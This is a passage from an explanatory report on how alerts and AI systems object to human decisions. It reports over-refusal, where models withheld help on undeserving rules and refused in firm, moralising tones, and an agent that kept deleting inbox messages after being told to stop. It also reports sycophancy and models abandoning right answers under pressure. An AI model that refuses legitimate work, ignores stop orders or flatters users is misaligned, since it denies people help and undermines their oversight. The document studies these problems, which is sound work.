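Force probably explains much of this difference, but not all of it, because the level depended on the type of fault. Doctors dropped 68% of the prescriptions flagged for dosage or frequency, but 2% of those flagged for an unsuitable diagnosis. In April, pharmacists also rewrote the dosage rule for a nasal spray given to children, and flags for that spray rose from between two and four a month to about 3,000 in May. The published counts imply that this spray accounts for at least 30% of the prescriptions stopped at the middle level. The study took the software's rules as the standard, so it can't show how many of the flagged prescriptions would have harmed anyone.

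Once doctors had documented a reason, 97% of their prescriptions went through. If a pharmacist was online, the software sent them the disputed prescription and issued it if they did not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists decided 1,089 cases and approved 80% of them. Either most of the doctors' reasons were good or 30 seconds is too short to find the fault. When pharmacists disapproved, doctors could still overrule them by documenting a reason, but 63% of these prescriptions were never issued. The pharmacists' objections evidently swayed some doctors who had already rejected the software's.

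### Why doctors override most drug alerts

Doctors override most of the alerts they see. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%. Newer figures are near the top of that range. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 38%.

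Many of these overrides were probably correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts usually checked overrides against patients' records and published guidelines, and judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, but 0% to 95% for alerts about interactions between drugs. For interaction alerts, two studies of intensive care in 2016 reported 0% and 82%, so the share judged appropriate must depend heavily on which alerts a hospital switches on and how strictly the experts judge.

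Alerts are often irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined 382 alerts and found that only 28 (7%) were clinically relevant, although its authors chose drugs whose alerts doctors often override. Some overrides only postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts about blood pressure treatment, and their most common reasons included planning to repeat the measurement and planning to talk to the patient.

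Dismissing a valid alert can still harm patients. Five of the 23 studies looked for harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five found more adverse drug events. The overall benefit of alerts is less certain. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. But the share was 62% among randomised trials and 89% among weaker designs, and most studies failed the review's quality criteria. Only 11 measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

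### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Two randomised trials in Philadelphia tested more forceful alerts for doctors and nurse practitioners who prescribed the blood thinner warfarin with a drug that raises the risk of bleeding. In one, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), the other drug was an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The trial compared an alert that the prescriber had to answer with a passive one. Prescribers gave up the order after 25% of the alerts they had to answer and 28% of the passive ones, so requiring a response did not make them heed the alert more often.

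The other trial used an almost complete hard stop, this time for the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians to the new alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned them about the risk (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. To go ahead, clinicians had to phone the pharmacy or record that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

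Clinicians went at least ten minutes without reordering the drug after 57% of the 194 hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have triggered one. But the researchers found that treatment had suffered for four of the 52 patients whose orders set off the alert. One waited a day for warfarin, another waited three days for it, a third waited three days for the antibiotic, and a fourth, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive measure. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early. The board had at first asked whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group.

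The trial shows how over-deference can go unnoticed. A doctor who overrides an alert leaves a record of the decision, but a patient who doesn't get a drug may be noticed only if someone checks, as these researchers did every month. The trial doesn't show that the hard stop did more harm than good, because nobody counted the bleeds it prevented. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", for cases with no alternative, such as when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

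### Alert fatigue

The Philadelphia hard stop had its greatest effect in its first three months, and then clinicians complied less and less. People who work with alerts call this decline alert fatigue, a term that covers two processes. One is habituation, in which a person stops noticing a signal after seeing it many times, and the other is overload, in which a person has too many signals to sort through and stops looking for the useful ones.

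Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013, these clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

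Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. When Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders over time, they found no steady decline, which counts against simple habituation. But they also cite a study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may depend on the kind of alert.

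If each added reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, the total number accepted would peak at three reminders per visit. Compared with one reminder, a clinician would accept 1.4 times as many in total with two (2 × 0.7), 1.47 times as many with three, and 1.37 times as many with four. The median in this study was 3.2 per visit. The calculation assumes that the reminders caused the drop in acceptance. Clinicians with more reminders also had sicker patients, and although the analysis adjusted for this, other differences between clinicians could still explain the drop.

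People can keep heeding a narrow alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on an alert that appeared only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 60% to 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. According to the published counts, they accepted 96% of the alerts for patients who had not taken such a painkiller before, but 40% for those who had. Doctors apparently weighed the alert against what they knew of the patient, although past tolerance of a painkiller doesn't prove that it is safe.

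The timing of an alert also affects whether people heed it. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. A more forceful alert at that moment would delay them without making the advice more useful.

### Warnings in web browsers

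Browsers give the same kind of warning to far more people. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported on more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and about a quarter of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, which appear when the browser cannot confirm a site's identity, the figures were a third for Firefox and 70% for Chrome.

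Part of the gap between Firefox and Chrome came from design. Firefox required more clicks to continue, and by default it remembered the user's decision, so people saw fewer repeat warnings. When Felt and colleagues later copied Firefox's warning into Chrome, the change closed only part of the gap.

Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, in work reported in 2015. They used short, plain sentences, made the button for leaving the site prominent and moved the option to continue out of immediate view. The share of users who turned back rose by nearly 30 percentage points, because of the layout rather than a better understanding of the threat. Surveys showed that people still did not understand the threat well, and the team wrote that it had failed at its goal of helping them do so.

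Turning back is the right choice if someone is intercepting the connection, but most certificate warnings have harmless causes. In 2017, Acer and colleagues estimated that hundreds of millions of browser warnings a month have causes other than attacks. They traced more than half of the errors in their sample to the user's device or network, for example a clock set to the wrong date. The redesign therefore probably made people heed false warnings as well as real ones. Acer's team instead added warnings that named a cause the user could fix. A user who learns that their clock is wrong can correct it and clear the warning without having to guess whether to trust the site.

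Repetition also makes people pay less attention to these warnings. In 2018, Anthony Vance and colleagues reported a three-week experiment in which people saw permission warnings as they installed apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings much less as the weeks passed, but the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. A new appearance can make someone look again, but it doesn't help them judge whether the warning is right.

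### Approving what an agent does

People who delegate their email, purchases or programming to software agents now face these problems too. Many agents show a permission prompt before they act. The prompt is a soft stop, but it isn't always an objection, because it may appear even when nothing is wrong.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. But 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The paper also cites a report that users approve 93% of the prompts from the programming agent Claude Code. As with drug alerts,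 a high approval rate could mean that people are careless or that most of the requests are fine.

One way to reduce the clicking is to let people set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group first wrote its own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

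| | Approved each action | Model reviewed first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Some people in the rules group joined later, without random assignment. In the first, randomised sample, the gap was 25.0 points, but its rules group had only 16 people. The gap between the rules and the model's review was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

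The rules were weak mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group. Only ten of 35 people chose a "never" rule for private information. That rule would have blocked every attempt to read private information without stopping any necessary action, though people could not have known this when they wrote their rules.

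It is less clear why this group approved so much. Its prompts left out any action that a person had already banned, so the remaining actions may have seemed more acceptable. That could explain the higher approval rate, but not why the group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes the bans. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan did not ask for their reasons, and all three groups reported a strong sense of control.

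The model's review is the closest of the three designs to an objection. Seven of its ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 when people were asked to approve everything, yet people did not block more overreach. The prompts described each action neutrally, without the model's reason for referring it. A prompt that added "you didn't ask for this" might have worked better, but the study didn't test one.

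People also need a reliable way to stop a machine. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Software outside the agent can block an action more reliably than an instruction can, but it has to recognise the action first. When Yan tested a program that sorted agents' tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

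### Replies to agents' code reviews

When an agent reviews code, its objections have very little force, because in many projects the programmer can ignore its comments on a proposed change. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 such comments by three agents in 341 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People marked 73% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's.

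These rates are far higher than those at which doctors accept drug alerts, even though most drug alerts interrupt the doctor, so the usefulness of an objection may matter more than its force. But a discussion counts as "resolved" once someone closes it, even if they changed nothing. Some projects don't let anyone merge a change until every discussion is closed, which gives people a reason to close them.

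Developers left about 15,700 comments unresolved, and replied to only 7% of those. Cynthia and colleagues classified 470 of the discussions that followed:

| Developer's reply | Discussions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment without marking it resolved | 114 | 24% |
| Said the code was intentional | 112 | 24% |
| Said the comment was wrong | 67 | 14% |
| Disagreed with it or questioned its claim | 39 | 8% |
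| Wanted more discussion | 36 | 8% |
| Passed the work to the agent or a colleague | 31 | 7% |
| Postponed the change | 25 | 5% |
| Accepted the flaw as a trade-off | 19 | 4% |
| Said the code already dealt with it | 12 | 3% |
| Dismissed it as worthless | 11 | 2% |

Experienced contributors gave 81 of the 112 replies that defended the code as intentional. One developer explained that an alert was supposed to stay on screen until the page next loaded. Such decisions were not always visible in the code, and a hard stop would have forced people to argue with the agents or undo deliberate work. These cases all drew replies, so they may not represent the thousands that people ignored.

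Developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included a ready-made code change, compared with 64.6% of the rest. A suggested change makes an objection easier to heed instead of harder to override. It also gives the developer something specific to inspect. The study can't separate the effects of these two advantages, and it didn't check whether the accepted suggestions were correct.

### When more force is worth its cost

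The earlier cost formula shows when a hard stop is better than a soft one. As before, p is the share of objections that are sound, h and f are the shares of sound and unsound ones that people heed (here at the soft stop), and L1 and L2 are the losses from dismissal and over-deference. A hard stop saves p(1 − h)L1, because nobody can dismiss a sound objection any more. It adds (1 − p)(1 − f)L2, because nobody can override an unsound one. It is worthwhile if

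L1 / L2 > (1 − p)(1 − f) / (p(1 − h))

Whether a hard stop is justified can depend as much on the accuracy of the alerts as on the size of the danger. Suppose doctors heed 30% of sound alerts and 5% of unsound ones when they can override them. If 7% of the alerts are sound, as in the sample of 382, a hard stop is justified only if ignoring a sound alert does at least 18 times as much damage as obeying an unsound one. If 90% are sound, as they might be for isotretinoin in pregnancy, a hard stop is justified even if ignoring a sound alert does only a sixth as much damage as obeying an unsound one.

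Inaccurate alerts also use up attention that people will need for accurate ones later, and making them harder to dismiss uses up more. If a hospital turned its irrelevant alerts into soft stops that required a typed reason, staff would probably spend more time typing and give the alerts less thought.

The case for making an objection hard to override is stronger when the action is rare, irreversible and could do serious harm. An agent that needs a second person's approval to delete a company's main database will interrupt people so rarely that they are unlikely to get used to it. If the objection is wrong, someone can usually delete the database the next day, whereas a mistaken deletion may be permanent.

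A hard stop is less suitable when the action is common and mistakes are rare. Suppose that one file deletion in 1,000 is a mistake, and a check flags 95% of mistaken deletions and 1% of the others. Per 1,000 deletions, it will flag about one mistake and ten harmless cases, so only about 9% of its objections will be correct. A hard stop would therefore mostly block good decisions, even though the check seems accurate. A better remedy is to make the action reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. For reversible actions, Yan similarly suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

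The risk of serious harm is not enough to justify a hard stop if waiting is also dangerous. Taking warfarin with the antibiotic can cause serious bleeding, but a patient who needs either drug can't always wait three days for it.

### Why someone must be able to overrule

The main argument for letting people overrule a machine is that nobody can write down every exception in advance. The Philadelphia alert made an exception for one kind of pneumonia and required a phone call for everything else. Shanghai's pharmacists approved four in five of the disputed prescriptions they decided, and developers often had reasons for their code that weren't available to the agent. A person who is responsible for the result also needs the power to change it, because otherwise they are blamed for the software's decision.

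The European Union's AI Act likewise requires that human overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. But they also argue that long use of AI wears down the attention and skill that overseers need. The legal power to overrule a machine is of little use to a tired supervisor who approves everything.

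The strongest argument against a guaranteed override is that the person in charge may be the one making the mistake. They may be rushed, deceived by a fraudster or acting in bad faith, and a one-click override doesn't protect against any of these. This is a good reason to deny an instant override to whoever is at the keyboard, but it doesn't justify a stop that no one can lift. A system can require two people to agree to an irreversible action. In an emergency, it can let one person go ahead at once and have a colleague review the decision afterwards.

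Any override route has to work in the time available. Clinicians in Philadelphia could always phone the pharmacy, but patients still went without treatment for days. A hospital that installs a hard stop should measure how long an override takes at 3 a.m. and check what happened to patients whose doctors never requested one.

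## What are current AI systems trained to say when they object?

An override route doesn't help someone who doesn't know that a machine has objected. How a company trains a chatbot largely determines whether it discloses its objection and what reason it gives. In most experiments on refusals, researchers wrote or chose the replies themselves, so those experiments can't show how often real systems give each kind of reply.

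### How models word their refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked*, an August 2026 study by Li, Wang and colleagues, examined how 16 models each replied to 200 prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. Four of the 16 were models already in the set, run again with a reasoning mode switched on. GPT-5.5 coded the 3,200 replies for what the model did, what reason it gave for refusing, and how it worded the refusal. Two people also coded 77 of the refusals, and GPT-5.5's label for the reason matched the one they agreed on in 72 cases.

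The models answered 21% of the prompts in full or in part, and a filter blocked another 2%. Nearly all the rest (2,461 replies) were refusals written by the models.

| Reason for refusing | Share of refusals | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics: the request is harmful, illegal or improper | 70% | The user |
| None | 23% | Unstated |
| Policy: the model's rules forbid it | 6% | The company |
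| Inability | 1% | The machine's limits |

The last column is based on Li and colleagues' argument that the reason a model gives could affect what people do next. People told that the model lacks the ability may look for a better tool, and those told that a company's rules forbid the request may try another company. People given an ethical reason may drop the idea or explain an innocent purpose. The study analysed only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether users respond in these ways.

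Company policy may be the most accurate reason a model can give for refusing, since the company chose the model's training, but citing it gives the user little to assess. Users can assess an ethical reason, but if the refusal is mistaken, that reason may amount to a false accusation.

Not every ethical reason is an accusation, though. The category includes any reply that mentions harm, and "this could hurt someone" doesn't blame the person asking. A separate code recorded whether a reply called the request or the intention behind it wrong. By that measure, about 62% of all the refusals contained moral criticism. The rate varied widely between models:

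| Model | No reason | Ethical reason | Moral criticism | Apology | Gave other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 8% | 4% | 94% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 73% | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 9% | 87% | 61% | 4% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 89% | 88% | 40% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 89% | 78% | 0% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 75% | 91% | 4% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 10% | 77% | 78% | 25% | 33% |
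| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 21% | 11% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 75% | 72% | 61% | 45% |

GPT-4o and two Llama models produced 390 of the 567 refusals that gave no reason. Without those three older models, the share of refusals that gave an ethical reason rises from 70% to 84%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. Across all the models, 39% of refusals gave some other help and 55% offered to give it.

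None of the models hedged a refusal. Hedging may have been unnecessary, because every prompt was meant to be unsafe. But a user who gets a mistaken refusal in the same firm tone has no sign that the model might be wrong.

The wording of refusals did not always suit the subject. About 40% of the refusals on suicide and self-harm contained moral criticism, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Li and colleagues also think some expressions of concern could provoke people. For example, one model refused to explain how to paralyse someone with a knife, then suggested professional support if the user was having thoughts of harming others. That suggestion seems reasonable, even if it offends.

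Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they begin with an apology, then lecture users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". Judging by the newer counts, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have since stopped apologising but still lecture users. People who rated robots' refusals might not welcome the change, since they found it most appropriate for a robot to apologise and then refuse directly.

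Even the newest models in the count are no longer current. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists a November 2026 release of GPT-6.2, and that model's refusals may be worded differently.

### Refusing whether or not a rule deserves obedience

All 200 prompts in that study were supposed to be unsafe, so it can't show whether models refuse the right requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested this with 1,290 requests, generated by a language model, for help getting around a rule. In the control cases, the rule was just and properly applied. In the others, the authority behind the rule was illegitimate, the rule was indefensible, it was applied unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates by family status.

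Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models gave usable help in 4.2% of the control cases and 24.6% of the others. The remaining replies include some that offered sympathy or suggested legal channels but not the help the person had asked for.

If half of all such requests concerned rules that deserve obedience, the chance that a refusal was warranted would be

0.958 / (0.958 + 0.754) ≈ 56%

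A user who knew nothing else would start at 50%, so they would learn almost nothing about the rule from the refusal. Some refusals had another reason, because the help required dangerous knowledge. But the models also withheld help in 60% of the cases that required no such knowledge, even though the rule did not deserve to be obeyed.

Models from the GPT-5.4 family helped in 8% to 11% of the cases with undeserving rules, while Grok 4 helped in 58%. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok 4 was more permissive without being more discriminating, because it also helped in 33.5% of the control cases. But the gap between its two rates was 24.5 percentage points, slightly above the average gap of 20.3, so by that measure it distinguished between the two kinds of rule about as well as the average model.

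Many models seemed to recognise the problem but refused anyway. In more than half of the refusals involving undeserving rules, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, although human checks suggested that the automated judge overcounted these discussions. When a refusal includes this discussion, the user at least has some reasoning to dispute.

A chatbot does have reason to be cautious, because it hears only one side. The study included only cases where the injustice was obvious from the message, but a real tenant could leave out the landlord's best argument. That uncertainty would justify asking a question, or giving help on the condition that the user's account is accurate, but it doesn't justify treating every rule alike.

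### What developers want models to disclose

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains refusals. Its earlier model o3 had learned to either comply or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows that this made o3 easy to fool. It gave full technical details for setting off fireworks by remote control in response to one request, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same details.

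The new method trains a model to choose between a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets scores from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), and the reward is h × s. With invented scores, a full but dangerous answer gets 1 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

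The helpfulness score also rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", but the instruction for general guidance doesn't require the model to mention that it has left something out. A vague answer could therefore score as high as an open one unless the grader marks it down for concealment. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-5 said that it couldn't give detailed instructions for the fireworks, explained why, and then pointed to safety standards. Zheng and colleagues left this combination out of their experiment.

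In a controlled comparison on prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers found the newly trained model more helpful in 53% of cases and the model trained to refuse more helpful in 30%. They rated the two about equally safe. OpenAI's automated grader also scored the new model much higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, but its scale gave the lowest score to any hard refusal, which accounts for part of the gain. *ALTSTEER* describes other training research that has also moved from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

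OpenAI sets out its wider aims for how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. A model that did this would not present a deliberately incomplete answer as complete, and if it refused a request but was unsure about refusing, it would say so.

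Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining but requires it to be open about not helping. Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes the passage, which asks Claude to act as "a transparent conscientious objector" and not to give a worse answer while implying that this is its best.

OpenAI's training method therefore rewards a model for giving a reason, but may not penalize it for leaving something out without saying so. Anthropic forbids such silent omissions but doesn't require its models to give a reason. A person who knows that a chatbot has withheld something can look for help elsewhere, but they need the reason to judge whether the chatbot was right to withhold it. In practice, Claude models usually give a reason. Li and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92% of its refusals.

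*Claude's Constitution* also warns against defensive habits. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs.

Both companies limit objections to human control. Askell and Carlsmith write that accepting oversight "does not mean blind obedience", but that Claude should not undermine people with the proper authority when they tell it to stop. Claude may therefore refuse to do something harmful, but if told to stop, it can only protest. They reason that training is imperfect, so a model could be confident and wrong. OpenAI's revised Spec adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

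### How training can weaken an objection

A chatbot often learns what to say from people's preferences. First, raters compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to predict their choices. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If raters like agreement, each step passes that preference on, and the last step can amplify it.

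Suppose a user describes a flawed plan. The untrained chatbot praises the plan half the time and points out the flaw the other half, and raters prefer the praise in 60% of comparisons. In the standard model of such choices, the praise scores higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of praise become

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the chatbot praises the flawed plan 98% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters could become a chatbot's fixed habit.

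Raters also choose before anyone knows how the plan will turn out. An objection to deleting a database is annoying immediately, but nobody credits it for preventing a failure because the failure never happens.

There is good evidence that training can make AI models tell users what they want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this tendency, called sycophancy, in five leading assistants. Both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a truthful one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse dangerous decisions. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

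Competition may also discourage companies from training models to object. A company whose model raised more objections might lose users to one whose model didn't, even if the objections were sound. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses votes between paired replies to study how refusals affect which models people choose.

The refusals that Li and colleagues counted show little sign of pressure to win users' approval. They were explicit, unhedged and often critical. Reward models have also tended to rank partial compliance below open refusals, even though users prefer partial compliance. This is probably because developers grade replies to dangerous requests against separate safety rules. If so, training for approval should do the most damage to objections that no safety rule requires, such as telling someone that their business plan won't work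 or that they owe a friend an apology.

### What people do without the objection

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied the second kind of case in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take steps to repair the relationship than those who received less agreeable replies. Yet they rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

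Training on these ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to make amends. The outcome was participants' stated willingness, not their behaviour, and nobody could establish who was at fault in their own conflicts. Some of them may have been right to refuse to apologise, but a chatbot that sides with everyone can't help people tell when that is the case.

People don't always reward agreement. A 2024 randomised study by María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy reduced people's trust in an assistant. Perhaps people dislike flattery when they notice it but enjoy agreement that seems sincere. If so, their ratings would discourage only obvious flattery.

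### Keeping a sound objection under pressure

A model may raise a sound objection and then abandon it when the user pushes back. Like the Nao robot on the desk, a chatbot should drop its objection when the user gives it a relevant new fact, but not when the user only insists.

SycEval, a 2025 test by researchers at Stanford University, challenged models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families after they had answered questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in 58% of cases. In about 44% of all cases, the change corrected a wrong answer, and in about 15% it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Because these are shares of all cases, they don't show how often models abandoned answers that were right to begin with. Challenges that cited a source were the most likely to make a model abandon a right answer, evidently because the models were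 responding to the appearance of evidence, which a user can easily fake.

Another test, BrokenMath, gave models false but plausible mathematical statements to prove. Even the best model went along with the falsehood 29% of the time. Models have since become much better at mathematics, so that figure is probably out of date. But greater ability may not fix the problem, because a model can agree with a user's claim even when it is able to identify the claim as false.

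### Whether better criteria can fix this

Training can also make models more willing to disagree. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on invented conversations in which the right response didn't depend on the user's opinion, which reduced sycophancy without harming general performance. In 2026, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia worked out how training amplifies raters' bias towards agreement, and derived a penalty to correct for it. Safe-completion training is another example, because it rewards a clear refusal as a form of help instead of leaving raters to punish it.

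Companies also report progress. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than its predecessor. OpenAI updated GPT-6 to use less flattery on the day it revised the Model Spec. However, according to Releasebot's copy of the notes, the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. A model can drop the compliments and still endorse a bad plan, so less flattery doesn't necessarily mean better objections.

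Written principles give developers a standard other than users' approval, but only if training makes models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision either, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the revision's new examples, so these examples teach a model little about hard cases.

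Better criteria should work best where someone can check whether the objection was right. A rater who has seen the access log can reward an agent for refusing to delete a database that is still in use, and penalize it for refusing when the database is idle. But a rater judging advice about a quarrel has only one person's account, and may well prefer the reply that sides with that person.
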